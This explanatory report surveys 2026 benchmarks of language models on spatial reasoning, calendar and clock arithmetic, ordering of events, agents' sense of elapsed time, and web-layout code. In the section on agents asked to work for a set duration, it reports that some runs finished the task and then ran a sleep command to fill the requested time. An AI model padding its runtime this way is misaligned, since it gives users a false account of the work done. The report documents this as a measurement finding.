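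The correct order also depends on the handedness of the axes, which varies between programs. The example above uses right-handed axes, but the game engine Unity uses left-handed ones, where forward is (0, 0, 1) and right is still (1, 0, 0). In Unity, forward × up gives (−1, 0, 0), which is left, so the same line of code is correct in the example above and wrong in Unity. Training text presumably contains many examples of both orders, so a model can't reliably choose between them by how often it has seen each.

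A score of zero out of 16 probably overstates the weakness somewhat. For these questions, models had to write their solution as a short sequence of named operations, and the scorer rejected answers that left out a required operation. Snap lists missing operations, a missing final answer line and reversed signs among the most common reasons for failure, but gives no count for each. Some of the 16 answers may have had the correct direction in the wrong format. Still, the best models got only 7 of the 12 vector questions right, though most of them were close to perfect in other categories that year.

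Some missing operations do change the answer. Snap reports that models often did not normalise a vector (scale it to length 1), and that 12 of the 16 models failed a question about the direction of a ricochet. When a ball moving in direction d hits a surface with perpendicular n, it bounces off in the direction d − 2(d · n)n, provided n has length 1. If d is (1, −1, 0) and n is (0, 1, 0), the ball leaves along (1, 1, 0), which is correct. If n is (0, 2, 0), which points the same way, the formula gives (1, 7, 0), sending the ball almost straight up.

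Models handled placement constraints well in this benchmark as long as the problems were short. Nine models answered every question in that category correctly, and 15 of the 16 missed at most one. In a harder task, models had to repair an interface floating in a 3D scene. Every movable element had to be visible, none could overlap, and the model could move only those that needed moving. Five of the six models in one run failed, mostly because they placed elements at the wrong depth or moved more of them than necessary. Models face similar problems in two dimensions when they generate web pages.

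### Descriptions from another viewpoint

Models also make errors when the frame of reference changes in ordinary prose. An allocentric description uses fixed directions, as in "the desk is against the north wall". An egocentric description uses the viewpoint of an observer or an object, as in "the desk is to the left of the bed". For *SpatialText*, Jiang, Qin and Li (2026) collected both kinds of description from people looking at photographs of rooms, and asked models about the text alone.

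When the text stated the answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 found it about 93% of the time, whether the text described positions using fixed directions or an observer's viewpoint. When the model had to infer where things were relative to each other, it got 50 of 56 questions right with fixed directions but only 12 of 28 with an observer's viewpoint. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, got the same two scores on the inference questions.

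One recurring error involves a person lying on their back with their head to the north. Seen from above, the person faces the viewer, so their left hand is to the east. Models tended to place it to the west, probably because "left" and "west" go together on maps and in much of their training text.

This evidence is limited because the models that Jiang and colleagues tested, apart from DeepSeek-V3.2, have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and only 46 of the 485 questions about these rooms use egocentric descriptions.

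A larger benchmark suggests that stronger models have closed part of the gap. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,892 questions about scenes described in text, most of them multiple-choice. On questions that require taking up another viewpoint, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.7%, slightly above the human score of 71.2%, while GPT-4o scored 51.3%. On mentally rotating a set of coordinates, Gemini scored only 45%, compared with 68% for people. Rebuilding a map of a whole place from a description of a walk was hard for models and people alike. Gemini scored 8.3% and people scored 26.8%. Over the whole benchmark, Gemini scored 59.5%, the highest of any model, and people scored 74.4%.

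### One maze in two notations

The notation for a layout can matter as much as the layout itself. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave four models the same mazes in two notations. One is a list of connected cells, with entries such as "(0,0) <--> (0,1)", and the other is a grid of characters, with "#" for walls and "." for open floor. Told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of the 5-by-5 mazes from the list and 34% from the grid.

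The list already shows which cells connect, so a model can write down every cell one move from the start, then every cell two moves away, and so on until it reaches the exit. With the grid, the model first has to work out which cells are neighbours. Two cells that touch vertically are a whole row apart in the text, and nothing marks them as adjacent.

When the prompt didn't tell Gemini to reason in steps, its score on the list fell to 8%, while its score on the grid stayed at 34%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat also scored higher on the list than on the grid when they reasoned in steps, at 78% against 26% and 74% against 30%. GPT-5-mini did not, scoring 30% on the list and 32% on the grid.

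The low grid scores may partly reflect the grading. A path counted as correct only if it matched the stored solution exactly, although the mazes contained loops and often allowed more than one route. The four models' best grid scores at this size are all between 30% and 38%, which is suspiciously close for models that differ so much elsewhere. The test also used only 50 mazes of each size.

Changing the notation makes little difference when the new version states the same facts. Rodionov and colleagues converted some of their rooms from JSON to XML, both of which give every corner as a pair of numbers, and scores on the three tasks they checked moved by no more than about 3 points. A programmer who asks a model about a layout can therefore expect better answers from a list of coordinates or connections than from a drawing made of characters, as long as the model also has enough tokens to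 reason.

### Telling seeing apart from reasoning

When a layout is given as a picture, a model can answer wrongly because it misreads the picture or because it reasons badly about what the picture shows. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) separates the two by giving models the same scenes in different forms. Each scene contains four to eight coloured blocks, cylinders and other simple solids on flat ground. The model judges whether a statement about them is true, for example that one object is taller than another or would fit through a gap. The flat image gives the right impression for half of the statements and a misleading one for the other half.

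In one scene, a pink cube 1.12 units wide can fit through the gap behind it, which is 1.85 units wide. In the picture, however, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap is only 60, because the gap is farther from the camera and at a slant. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered from the picture that the cube doesn't fit. When they received a scale map of the scene from above, all three answered that it does.

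On 600 statements of medium difficulty, with reasoning effort set low, the three models scored 85.7%, 78.5% and 81.7% from the pictures. When Dan replaced the pictures with exact ground coordinates and a numerical definition of each relation, they scored 99.0%, 100.0% and 99.5%. The models could reason about these relations almost without error, so most of their mistakes came from working out the layout from the picture.

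The definitions also affected the scores. With coordinates alone, the models scored 92% to 96%, losing points largely because they used a looser definition of "between" than the benchmark's.

When asked to draw each scene from above, the models mostly kept the order of near and far but compressed the depth. In a typical GPT-5.5 map, the spread in depth relative to width was 0.61 of its true value, about the same as if the model had copied positions from the image. For Opus 5.5, it was 0.83. GPT-5.5 was right on 96% of statements when the picture gave the right impression and 61% when it was misleading. On statements about gaps where the picture was misleading, it scored 33%, which is worse than guessing.

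These results are consistent with the poor ones on furnished rooms. Comparing two or three objects with known coordinates takes a few calculations, whereas finding the largest empty rectangle means checking many candidates against every object in the room. The models Dan tested are also newer than those given the furniture questions.

Recent models still have difficulty with longer chains of inference from images. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif et al., 2026) tested 16 models with five questions about each computer-generated image, starting with direct observation. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 82.8% on observation, 76.6% on relations between objects, 65.3% on measurement and 52.4% on questions that combine several steps. All 16 models scored lowest on the combined questions. The images cover optics and physics as well as geometry, so the decline doesn't reflect spatial reasoning alone.

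### How quickly the scores are rising

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, presented in 2025, reported that the leading models of the time performed near chance on several classic tests of animal cognition. Scores on new tests now rise within a year.

*MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that tests models on spatial relations that stay the same when shapes are bent or stretched. Its reasoning tasks include working out which points in a maze are connected, which sheep are inside a fence, and whether a loop of rope is truly knotted. In the planning tasks, the model works through a puzzle by looking at a picture, making a move and looking again. On the Core Set of 3,900 tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 24.3% on reasoning and 19.8% on planning, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 59.5% and 49.8%.

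The improvement is very uneven. Between the same two models, the score rose from 14.0% to 81.3% on 3D mazes, but only from 26.3% to 33.3% on counting the holes in an object and from 31.3% to 35.3% on the sheep task. Some of the overall difference may also come from comparing models from two product lines, since the GPT-6 generation has its own Sol model.

Ge and colleagues also report results for an Extended Set, on which GPT-5.6-Sol scored 73.4% on reasoning and 59.8% on planning. That is about three times its score on the Core Set, because the two sets differ in their mix of difficulty. The Core Set is half Easy and half Hard. The Extended Set keeps the benchmark's original tasks, minus duplicates and tasks that also appear in the Core Set, which left 8,780 for scoring. Astra has no score on the Extended Set, so the 73.4% can't be compared with Astra's 59.5%.

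Human scores exist only for the Easy level, where people scored 94.2% on reasoning and 99.9% on planning, while Astra scored 76.3% and 81.9%. Astra matched people on flat mazes and on puzzles that involve connecting pipes or swapping coloured blocks. It did far worse than people at reading the order of beads on a string, picking out the enclosed sheep, counting holes and untangling ropes.

Many of the failures begin with misreading the image. Ge and colleagues classified a sample of wrong answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and InternVL3.5-241B. On reasoning tasks, 47.5% of the errors came from misreading the scene and 33.8% from not following the instructions, often because the reply ended before it reached an answer. On planning tasks, about half came from later stages, such as choosing a bad move or wrongly predicting its effect.

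### Whether longer reasoning helps

Results differ on how much more reasoning helps models with spatial questions. Guo and colleagues found clear gains from switching on a model's reasoning mode. Qwen3-8B rose from 37.9% to 45.0%, DeepSeek-V3.2 from 37.1% to 43.7%, and Qwen3-VL-32B from 45.9% to 51.1%. Of the models they tested in both modes, only InternVL3.5-4B got worse, and the drop was slight. Snap found no benefit in an earlier round of its tests. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview stayed at 90.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each lost 2 points. In the furnished rooms, reasoning models scored 10 to 40 points higher than other models on free floor area and the largest rectangle, but only a little higher on paths.

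Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers made the comparisons. Snap's models were already near the top of the scale, and in a benchmark of this size 2 points amount to one or two questions. Rodionov and colleagues compared different models rather than one model in two modes, and they prompted every model to write out its steps. They also limited reply length and counted answers that hit the limit as errors. This happened in about half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 31% of DeepSeek-R1's. The benefit of reasoning in those rooms could therefore be larger than the difference in scores.

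The kind of task seems to matter more. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 56.4% to 78.2% on questions about how an observer or object had moved, and from 31.6% to 49.6% on questions that required taking another viewpoint. Its score stayed near the 25% expected from guessing on mental rotation, and fell from 39% to 28% on predicting the result of a robot's action. Dan found that gains were also concentrated in certain tasks for models that were already strong. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.5's score on the misleading gap questions from 33% to 57%, but across all five relations it did much less to stop the picture from misleading the three models.

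Reasoning helps most when a model can write down an intermediate result and build on it. In the clearest case, the mazes, step-by-step reasoning took Gemini 2.5 Flash from 8% to 86% when the maze was given as a list of connections, but made no difference when it was given as a grid. The left strafe vector offers little to build on because its answer depends on one choice, the order of the cross product. A model that starts from the wrong convention can carry out every later step correctly and still send the character to the right. For tasks like this, Snap suggests describing the scene more compactly and stating the axis conventions more clearly.

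## Reasoning about dates, clocks and elapsed time

Times depend on conventions just as directions do. A clock reading identifies a moment only together with a date and a time zone, and a period of three months from 10 March ends on different days in British and German law. Questions about time call on three separate abilities:

- Calendar and clock arithmetic, such as working out what a clock in New York will show in 90 minutes.
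- Ordering events under constraints, for example deciding whether a strike ended before a factory closed when the text relates each of them only to other events.
- Knowing how much real time has passed, which an agent needs when someone tells it to work for an hour.

A text can contain everything a model needs to calculate with dates and put events in order, but it includes information about elapsed time only if software adds clock readings.

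### Hours that vanish and hours that repeat

On 8 March 2026, clocks in New York jumped from 02:00 to 03:00 for daylight saving time. Plain addition puts 90 minutes after 01:15 at 02:45, a time that did not exist in the city that day. A safer method goes through UTC, the international reference time, which has no daylight saving. New York was five hours behind UTC before the change and four hours behind after it:

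01:15 in New York = 06:15 UTC

06:15 UTC + 90 minutes = 07:45 UTC

07:45 UTC = 03:45 in New York

When clocks go back in autumn, some local times are ambiguous because they occur twice. In New York on 1 November 2026, the clocks went back from 02:00 to 01:00, so 01:30 occurred at both 05:30 and 06:30 UTC. If a server's log records local times without the offset from UTC, a job that started at 01:50 and ran for 20 minutes can appear to have ended at 01:10, before it began.

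*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (November 2026) introduced CivilTime-Bench to test date and time arithmetic. Its 11 task types include skipped and repeated hours, crossings of the international date line, counts of working days, week numbers around New Year, and time zones such as Kathmandu's, which is 5 hours 45 minutes ahead of UTC. A program generated 60,011 training questions and 10,000 test questions from templates. GPT-5 Pro wrote another 500 questions that imitate real requests about meetings, billing cut-offs and server logs, and three people checked them. An answer is marked correct only if it matches the expected answer exactly, including any offset from UTC.

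On the realistic questions, GPT-5-nano scored 73.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 57.8%. Four open-weight models scored between 10.2% and 28.0%, and a fifth mostly repeated the prompt. Some of the low scores came from badly formatted answers. Phi-4's score rose from 28.0% to 45.0% when the prompt spelled out the format and the conventions. But models also rounded Kathmandu's UTC offset, chose the wrong occurrence of a repeated hour, and moved the date the wrong way across the date line.

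Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised scores much more on the template questions than on the realistic ones. The table compares fine-tuning with putting eight solved examples of the same task type in the prompt.

| Model | Fine-tuned, template questions | Fine-tuned, realistic questions | Eight examples in the prompt, realistic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.6% | 39.6% | 42.2% |
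| Mistral-7B | 81.4% | 45.2% | 35.8% |
| Phi-4 | 74.6% | 36.6% | 46.4% |

For two of the three models, 60,011 training examples helped no more than eight well-chosen ones. For one task, the template questions require week numbers written as labels, while the realistic set stores dates as the answers. This mismatch accounts for only a little of the drop between the first two columns, because it affects 25 of the 500 questions. The template questions about repeated hours are also flawed. In 964 of the 1,134 that concern ambiguous times, the stored answer gives the same moment twice, so those questions don't test ambiguity.

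All seven models are small, and the test capped replies at 128 tokens where the model allowed it, which leaves little room for working in steps. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the strongest models of late 2026. They would probably do far better, because several of them followed 1,000 room swaps in Lee's tests, which is much harder than the three lines of working above. But this is an inference from a different task, and it assumes that the model takes the clock change into account.

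### Putting events in order

In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen showed that two stretches of time can stand in exactly 13 relations. One can end before the other starts ("before"), end at the moment the other starts ("meets"), or start first and end while the other is still going on ("overlaps"). Formally, X overlaps Y when

start(X) < start(Y) < end(X) < end(Y).

Some relations are easy to combine. If a strike came before an election and the election came before a trial, the strike came before the trial. Overlaps are harder. If the strike overlapped a drought and the drought overlapped a war, the strike may have ended before, just as, or after the war began. A solver has to keep all three possibilities open until another clue rules some out.

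Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, generated 1,200 puzzles of this kind at six levels of difficulty. They define the difficulty of a puzzle as

D = n^1.75 × w,

where n is the number of events and w is the average weight of the stated relations, from 0.8 for "equals" to 2.0 for "overlaps". Doubling the number of events therefore makes a puzzle about 3.4 times as difficult. The accuracy of the eight reasoning models they tested, which worked without tools, fell steadily as D rose, with a correlation of about −0.96.

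A solver also checked each step the models wrote. Mid-sized models reached the right answer through invalid steps at a rate of about 28%, and a grader who looked only at final answers would have counted these as successes. Some smaller models reasoned validly but then gave the wrong answer. On the hardest puzzles, small and mid-sized models often got stuck repeating themselves, while the more advanced ones mostly wrote valid reasoning that grew too long to finish.

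When events are told as a story, a model must also work out from the prose how they relate in time. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave five models 360 short narratives that rarely mention dates and asked for the relation between every pair of listed events. The median narrative has 17 events, so the answer is a 17-by-17 grid. The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, got 45.2% of the pairs right, which is less than the 60.7% a program would get by always answering "before".

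Most of that gap comes from formatting errors rather than mistakes about time. Models often wrote one symbol too many or too few in a row, and the scorer then discarded the whole row. When the researchers recovered as much as they could from the damaged rows, DeepSeek matched the score for always answering "before". On the pairs in its well-formed rows, it was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 59.4% for "before" on the same pairs. GPT-6-Luna was right on 72.8% of the pairs it answered, but in stories with more than 40 events its usable rows covered only 9.9% of the pairs.

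The remaining errors concern time. The models usually recovered which event came first and which took place during another, but they almost never recognized overlaps, which make up only 2.5% of the pairs. They did worst on flashbacks, where both the story and the list of events give the later event first. Sakhawat and colleagues also found that consistency was a poor guide to accuracy. Changing as few answers as possible to remove contradictions barely affected the accuracy of the answered pairs.

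### How much depends on knowledge

To work out the time in another city, a model needs the right UTC offsets and correct subtraction. In *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), one researcher classified 200 wrong answers that Llama3-70B gave to questions combining times and places. The model used the wrong offset for at least one place in 48.2% of them and mishandled daylight saving in 25.3%. Only 22.3% had both offsets right but the difference wrong.

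*Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* (Wang and Dong, 2026) tests the effect of missing facts more directly. Each puzzle gives several clues and asks for every date that fits all of them. For example, the clues might be that London was hosting the Summer Olympics for the third time that year, that the day was a Friday, and that it was the 13th of the month. The answer is 13 January, 13 April and 13 July 2012, and a model that gives only two of these dates scores zero. A second version of each puzzle replaces the clues that require outside knowledge with explicit dates, so the first clue in this example would give the year as 2012.

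GPT-5 scored 55.3% on the original puzzles without tools, the best result of the 13 models, and 84.7% on the versions with explicit dates. GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.2% to 63.0%. Web search helped with the facts, which are easy to look up, but the models almost always did even better when the puzzle stated the dates. Finding a fact and combining it with the other clues was therefore still harder than working from a stated date. More detailed instructions for reasoning in steps lowered GPT-5's score on the original puzzles to 47.3%.

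Wang and Dong's estimate of 80% human accuracy is based only on one of them trying 30 puzzles with a web browser. GPT-5 scored 50.1% on a fresh set of 600 puzzles, so differences of a few points mean little. All 13 models tested date from 2025.

Researchers usually divide tests of temporal reasoning into arithmetic and understanding relations such as before and after. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested whether this division matches what models learn. They trained six models on either the arithmetic or the relational questions from one benchmark, then tested them on another. If arithmetic were a single skill, practice on one set of arithmetic questions should help with another. Scores rose by 6.8 to 23.1 points on the dataset used for training, but changed by −3.2 to +1.1 points on a different dataset supposedly of the same type.

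Abbood and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each question on 18 demands, such as attention, comprehension, and several kinds of knowledge and reasoning. Quantitative reasoning was the single greatest demand in only 15 of 8,530 training questions, and logical reasoning in only one. The models' performance depended more on knowledge. They conclude that the benchmarks largely reward models for remembering how time typically works.

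This finding is as much about the benchmarks as the models, so a high score on "temporal arithmetic" is weak evidence that a model will handle an unfamiliar billing rule. Similarly, in CivilTime-Bench, fine-tuning on template questions did little to improve performance on realistic ones. The six models have 3 to 12 billion parameters and answered without a reasoning mode, and the transfer test used only two families of benchmarks. Larger reasoning models may therefore transfer more between datasets.

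### Tokens are not seconds

A model receives a sequence of tokens, which does not show how long any of them took to produce. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, 8 seconds through an online service, or 20 seconds on a home computer's graphics card. The model's input is the same in all three cases. Training text contains many statements about how long people take to do things, so a model can estimate how long a programmer needs for a task even if it cannot estimate how long it needs itself.

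In April 2026, Garikaparthi reported on four models' estimates of how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The paper's summary figure, an overestimate of 4 to 7 times, applies only to these two models. The two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, typically guessed too low, and their guesses did not correlate significantly with the real durations.

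The models were also poor at judging which of two tasks would take longer. Garikaparthi picked 11 pairs in which the task that looked harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 named the slower task correctly in only two. The differences could be small (9.4 seconds against 10.1 in one pair), but random guessing would have got about half right, so GPT-5 was apparently judging by difficulty. The models' estimates were still wrong after they had finished a task. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and 30 seconds for tool-using tasks that had taken 10 minutes.

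Agents can get around this by running a command that returns the time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether agents use these commands well enough to follow an instruction such as "work on this for a full 20 minutes". They ran each of 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to automated research, with three requested durations. Across all tasks, the durations were between about a minute and 60 hours. Every agent had access to a clock, and a timer that it could not see or change recorded how long it worked.

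| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical factor by which runs missed it | Increase in runtime when the request was 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |

The last column compares runs of the same task, because the longer run times were mostly requested for harder tasks. Fable ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, where its median run lasted 0.3 of the requested time. The harness mattered much less than the model. On a smaller set of tasks, Astra missed the requested time by a factor of 1.10 in Codex and 1.34 in Claude Code, while Fable missed it by a factor of about 3 in both.

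Fable's results reflect when it stops more than whether it can tell the time. It mostly worked for as long as the task needed, and many people would want an agent to stop once it has answered an exam question. On open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve, its runtime followed the requested time more closely. When asked to spend 10, 40 and 150 minutes on one optimisation problem, it stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes.

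An accurate runtime also does not prove that an agent spent the time working. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent seemed to finish and then ran a sleep command. Someone who asks for an hour of work and checks only the elapsed time would miss this.

In another experiment, the agents estimated how long a completed run had taken. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the clues about time from the record, the typical error grew fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable. The agents had evidently relied on timestamps and command output, so having the harness print the current time beside each result is an easy improvement.

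### Letting code do the calendar work

Clock and calendar calculations follow exact rules, so an obvious remedy is to have a program do them. In *SPAN*, Miao, Fu and Wei (2026) tried this on conversions between the Gregorian calendar and five others: the Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Shaka calendars. A typical question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for the date five days later in another. Six models without tools averaged 34.5% on 37,380 questions. An agent that could write code and call a date-conversion function scored 95.3%.

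These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is an average over models from 2024 and early 2025, and the agent ran on only one of them, GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 43.0% by itself, so the tool added 52 points. Web search raised its score only to 43.7%. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 59.3% without a tool and used far more tokens.

The same conversion function produced the answer key, so the test could not have revealed an error in the function. The test does show that GPT-4o could nearly always turn the question into the correct function call. That is easier than most calendar work in practice, because each question states the starting date, the interval and both calendars.

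Code helped less when calculation was not the main difficulty. On the original Time Puzzles, giving GPT-5 a Python interpreter lowered its score, both with and without web search. The interpreter raised GPT-4.1's score when the model also had search, but the score was still lower than on the puzzles with explicit dates. As with the furnished rooms in the previous section, exact calculation did not correct a badly chosen starting point.

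In the cases covered by a study of UK employment tribunals, the law gave a dismissed employee three months "beginning with" the day the job ended to bring a claim. The first day counts, so an employee dismissed on 10 March 2025 had until 9 June. The clock pauses while Acas, a public conciliation service, tries to settle the dispute, and the employee has at least a month to claim after conciliation ends. If the employee contacted Acas on 1 June and received its certificate on 20 June, the 19 paused days would move the deadline to 28 June, and the one-month minimum would then move it to 20 July.

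In *Time as Structure* (August 2026), Zhyrko, Verberne and Han had a model read the judgment and list the dated events, then used a program to do the counting. The program looks for the event that legally starts the period. If it finds no suitable event, or several that conflict, it outputs the reason instead of an answer. When people supplied the facts, the program agreed with six of seven tribunal rulings and matched both deadlines the judges had stated. The seventh judgment did not give the conciliation dates.

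GPT-5.4, reading the same cases and answering directly, got three of six deadlines right to the day. It subtracted the extra day every time, but in two of its seven answers the verdict was "in time" even though the working showed that the claim was late. Six of 21 answers across three GPT models contained this contradiction, which could lose a claimant the case, and none contained the reverse. The required format put the verdict before the arithmetic, so the models may have settled on a verdict before calculating, but the study's results don't establish whether that is the cause.

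For a larger test, Zhyrko and colleagues created 427 variants by moving the dismissal dates to either side of the deadline. They used a small open model, Gemma 4 E4B, both to answer directly and to extract events for the program. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Variants | Model with program | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 286 that the program answered | 258 (90.2%) | 175 (61.2%) |
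| 141 on which it gave no answer | 0 | 101 (71.6%) |
| All 427 | 258 (60.4%) | 276 (64.6%) |

Whether the program helps therefore depends on what happens when it gives no answer. Taking the model's own answer in those cases would have given 359 correct answers out of 427, or 84%, but 40 of the wrong ones would have come without any warning, so a lawyer might prefer to get no answer in those cases. All the variants come from seven original rows of data, and variants of one case tend to succeed or fail together, so the percentages could be quite different on other cases.

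### Exact arithmetic from the wrong rule

Almost all the program's errors in the tribunal test came from starting at the wrong event. The verdict was correct 98.3% of the time when Gemma extracted the right start date for the period, but only 53.8% of the time, close to chance, when it extracted the wrong one. In separate tests on contracts, an extractor counted 21 days from the date of a letter when the period in the clause ran from the agreement's entry into force. The arithmetic in such cases is correct, so checking it would not reveal the mistake.

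A correct verdict can also hide the error. In one of the tribunal tests, the model mistook an employee's grievance for the legal claim, and the program computed the deadline from the wrong event. The verdict was still right because the claim was far from the deadline. A useful test of date code therefore includes cases one day on either side of the limit.

The counting rule matters as much as the starting event. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a proposal for computer-checked legal reasoning, explains that German law normally doesn't count the day of the event. Three months from 10 March 2025 therefore ended on 10 June under the German rule and on 9 June under the British one. The German calculation also moves a deadline that falls on a non-working day. A program that used the British rule could give wrong deadlines for German cases without showing an error message.

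Ordinary date code contains similar choices. If a Python program attaches the New York time zone to 01:15 on 8 March 2026 and adds 90 minutes with the standard library, it gets 02:45, because the library adds the minutes to the clock reading. To add elapsed time, the programmer has to convert to UTC first. For 01:30 on 1 November, the library uses the earlier of the two possible moments, without warning, unless the program specifies the later one. The code reads well and gives correct results on almost every other day of the year, so a quick review or a test with an arbitrary date is unlikely to expose the mistake.

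A program can at least stop instead of guessing which time was meant. *ev-flow* (2026), software that generates artificial data on electric-car charging, stores every time in UTC and stops with an error if a query uses a local time that the clocks skipped or repeated. The user then has to specify the moment. Asking the user isn't enough in some tribunal cases, because the parties disagree about when the employment ended or whether a series of acts counts as one, and the starting date depends on how a judge decides. For these cases, Zhyrko and colleagues' program lists the possible dates with the deadline that follows from each.

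## Errors in code for page layout, parallel threads and games

Code for web pages, parallel threads and games can compile, read well and behave correctly until someone opens the page on a phone, two threads access the same variable at the wrong moment, or a player approaches a step from the other side. The fact that causes the failure isn't written in the code, so anyone who checks the code only by reading it has to infer that fact.

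### Where a browser puts things

Unlike the furnished rooms in the earlier tests, the code of a web page comes with few coordinates. It consists mainly of rules, written in HTML and CSS, that the browser uses to compute the position of every element for the screen being used.

Suppose a page shows three cards in a row, each at least 300 pixels wide, with gaps of 20 pixels. The row needs 3 × 300 + 2 × 20 = 940 pixels, which fits in a laptop window 1,280 pixels wide. On a phone with a screen 390 pixels wide, a visitor sees the first card and 70 pixels of the second. Adding a rule that lets the row wrap would stack the cards instead.

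To display properly on a phone, the page also needs the viewport setting, a line near the top of its code that makes the browser use the phone's real width. Without it, the browser typically lays the page out as if the screen were 980 pixels wide and then shrinks the result. All three cards then fit on the 390-pixel phone, but at 40% of their intended size, so 16-pixel text looks like 6-pixel text.

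Many automated tests of web pages would miss both mistakes. They check that a button exists, has the right label and triggers the right action, and a button beyond the edge of the screen can pass all three checks. A screenshot at desktop size also looks fine.

In *Does It Render Everywhere?*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often generated pages break in this way. They had eight tools reproduce 60 existing web pages in code from screenshots, then opened each result in nine combinations of device and browser. Two experienced web developers compared the Chrome on Windows version with the other eight versions and marked visible failures, not counting sensible adaptations to a smaller screen. Their dataset, WebCompat, appeared in August 2026.

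In the main analysis, 139 of the 203 generated pages (68%) broke in at least one combination, compared with 24 of the 60 pages written by people (40%). The table lists the tools from most to least robust. DCGen is an academic tool that divides a screenshot into parts before generating code. The last column is a language model's rating of the pages' overall quality, out of 15.

| Tool | Pages | Share that broke | Quality rating |
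|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 19 | 26% | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33 | 42% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4 | 23 | 43% | 6.2 |
| DCGen with Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 50% | 9.2 |
| Cursor | 14 | 79% | 7.3 |
| DCGen with GPT-4 | 25 | 84% | 6.4 |
| DCGen with GPT-5.1 | 28 | 93% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43 | 100% | 8.6 |

Quality ratings are a poor guide to robustness. Every page from GPT-5.1 broke somewhere, yet its pages were rated higher than those from v0, a commercial tool for building web pages. Measures of visual similarity are no better, because a page can closely match the original at one screen size and break at another. On one such measure, which compares a picture of the generated page with the original, GPT-5.1 scored 0.895 and v0 scored 0.872.

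The overall figure of 68% depends a good deal on the mix of tools. Without the 43 pages from GPT-5.1, it would be 60%. The researchers also discarded 226 of the 480 generated pages, including layouts with collapsible menus, which their method couldn't compare. Such menus are commonly used to adapt pages to phones, so the filter may have removed some of the better pages. But the comparison with people may favor the tools, because the human-written pages came from a different mix of sources. Among generated pages based on the most similar source, 78% broke.

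Screen size caused nearly all the layout failures. About two thirds of the generated pages failed only when the device changed, and 1% failed only when the browser changed. In the 139 broken pages, Guo and colleagues found a missing or misused viewport setting in 64 (46%), rows that could not wrap in 41 (29.5%), fixed sizes in 27 and badly fixed image sizes in 14. Some pages had more than one fault. The most common symptom was a page that shrank until it was too small to read comfortably.

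Almost all the generated code contained features meant to adapt the page to different screens. For example, the keyword for flexible rows appeared in 95% of cases. The models could evidently produce the right keywords, but they left out a line or a rule that the rest of the code depended on.

The prompts didn't mention phones, so the study measures what the tools do by default. A user who asks for a page that works on phones may get a better one. Pages from three of the eight tools broke about as often as pages made by people, or less often. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and since the most common cause is a single missing line, the failure rate could drop quickly in newer models.

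Repairing a faulty layout is harder than supplying a standard line of code. In *WebCompass*, Lei, Che and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,526 web tasks, including 600 repairs. For the repairs, they took working pages and introduced defects such as overlapping text, content overflowing its box, or one element covering another. The instructions gave only vague hints about what was wrong. Each model's lowest score was for locating the cause. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best at this, with 54.2 out of 100, compared with its 87.3 for keeping the page's interactive parts working. When a menu covers a button, the rule at fault may belong to the menu, the button or a box that contains one of them, so looking at the button's code alone won't show which.

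Lei and colleagues also describe visual quality as the weakest point of all ten models, in both editing pages and writing new ones. Their scores support this for editing. For new pages, visual design was the lowest score only for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The other eight models scored lower on implementing the requested functions than on visual design. The grader was Claude Opus 4.5, one of the ten models tested, though its scores agreed closely with those given by people.

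Models from mid-2026 still produce layout faults, but at lower rates. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *GameXpert-Bench*, had 15 models each write 97 browser games from short descriptions, then searched the evaluation reports for words such as "overlap" and "off-screen". The search flagged 15.2% of the 1,455 games, with rates of 7.2% for Claude Fable 5, 10.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 22.7% for Seed-2.1-pro. These rates are approximate, because a keyword search can miss faults described in other words and can flag a report that mentions overlap only to rule it out.

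### Two threads and one counter

A program can do several things at once by running several threads, which are sequences of instructions that share variables. The operating system and the processor determine how the threads' steps interleave, and the order can change from one run to the next.

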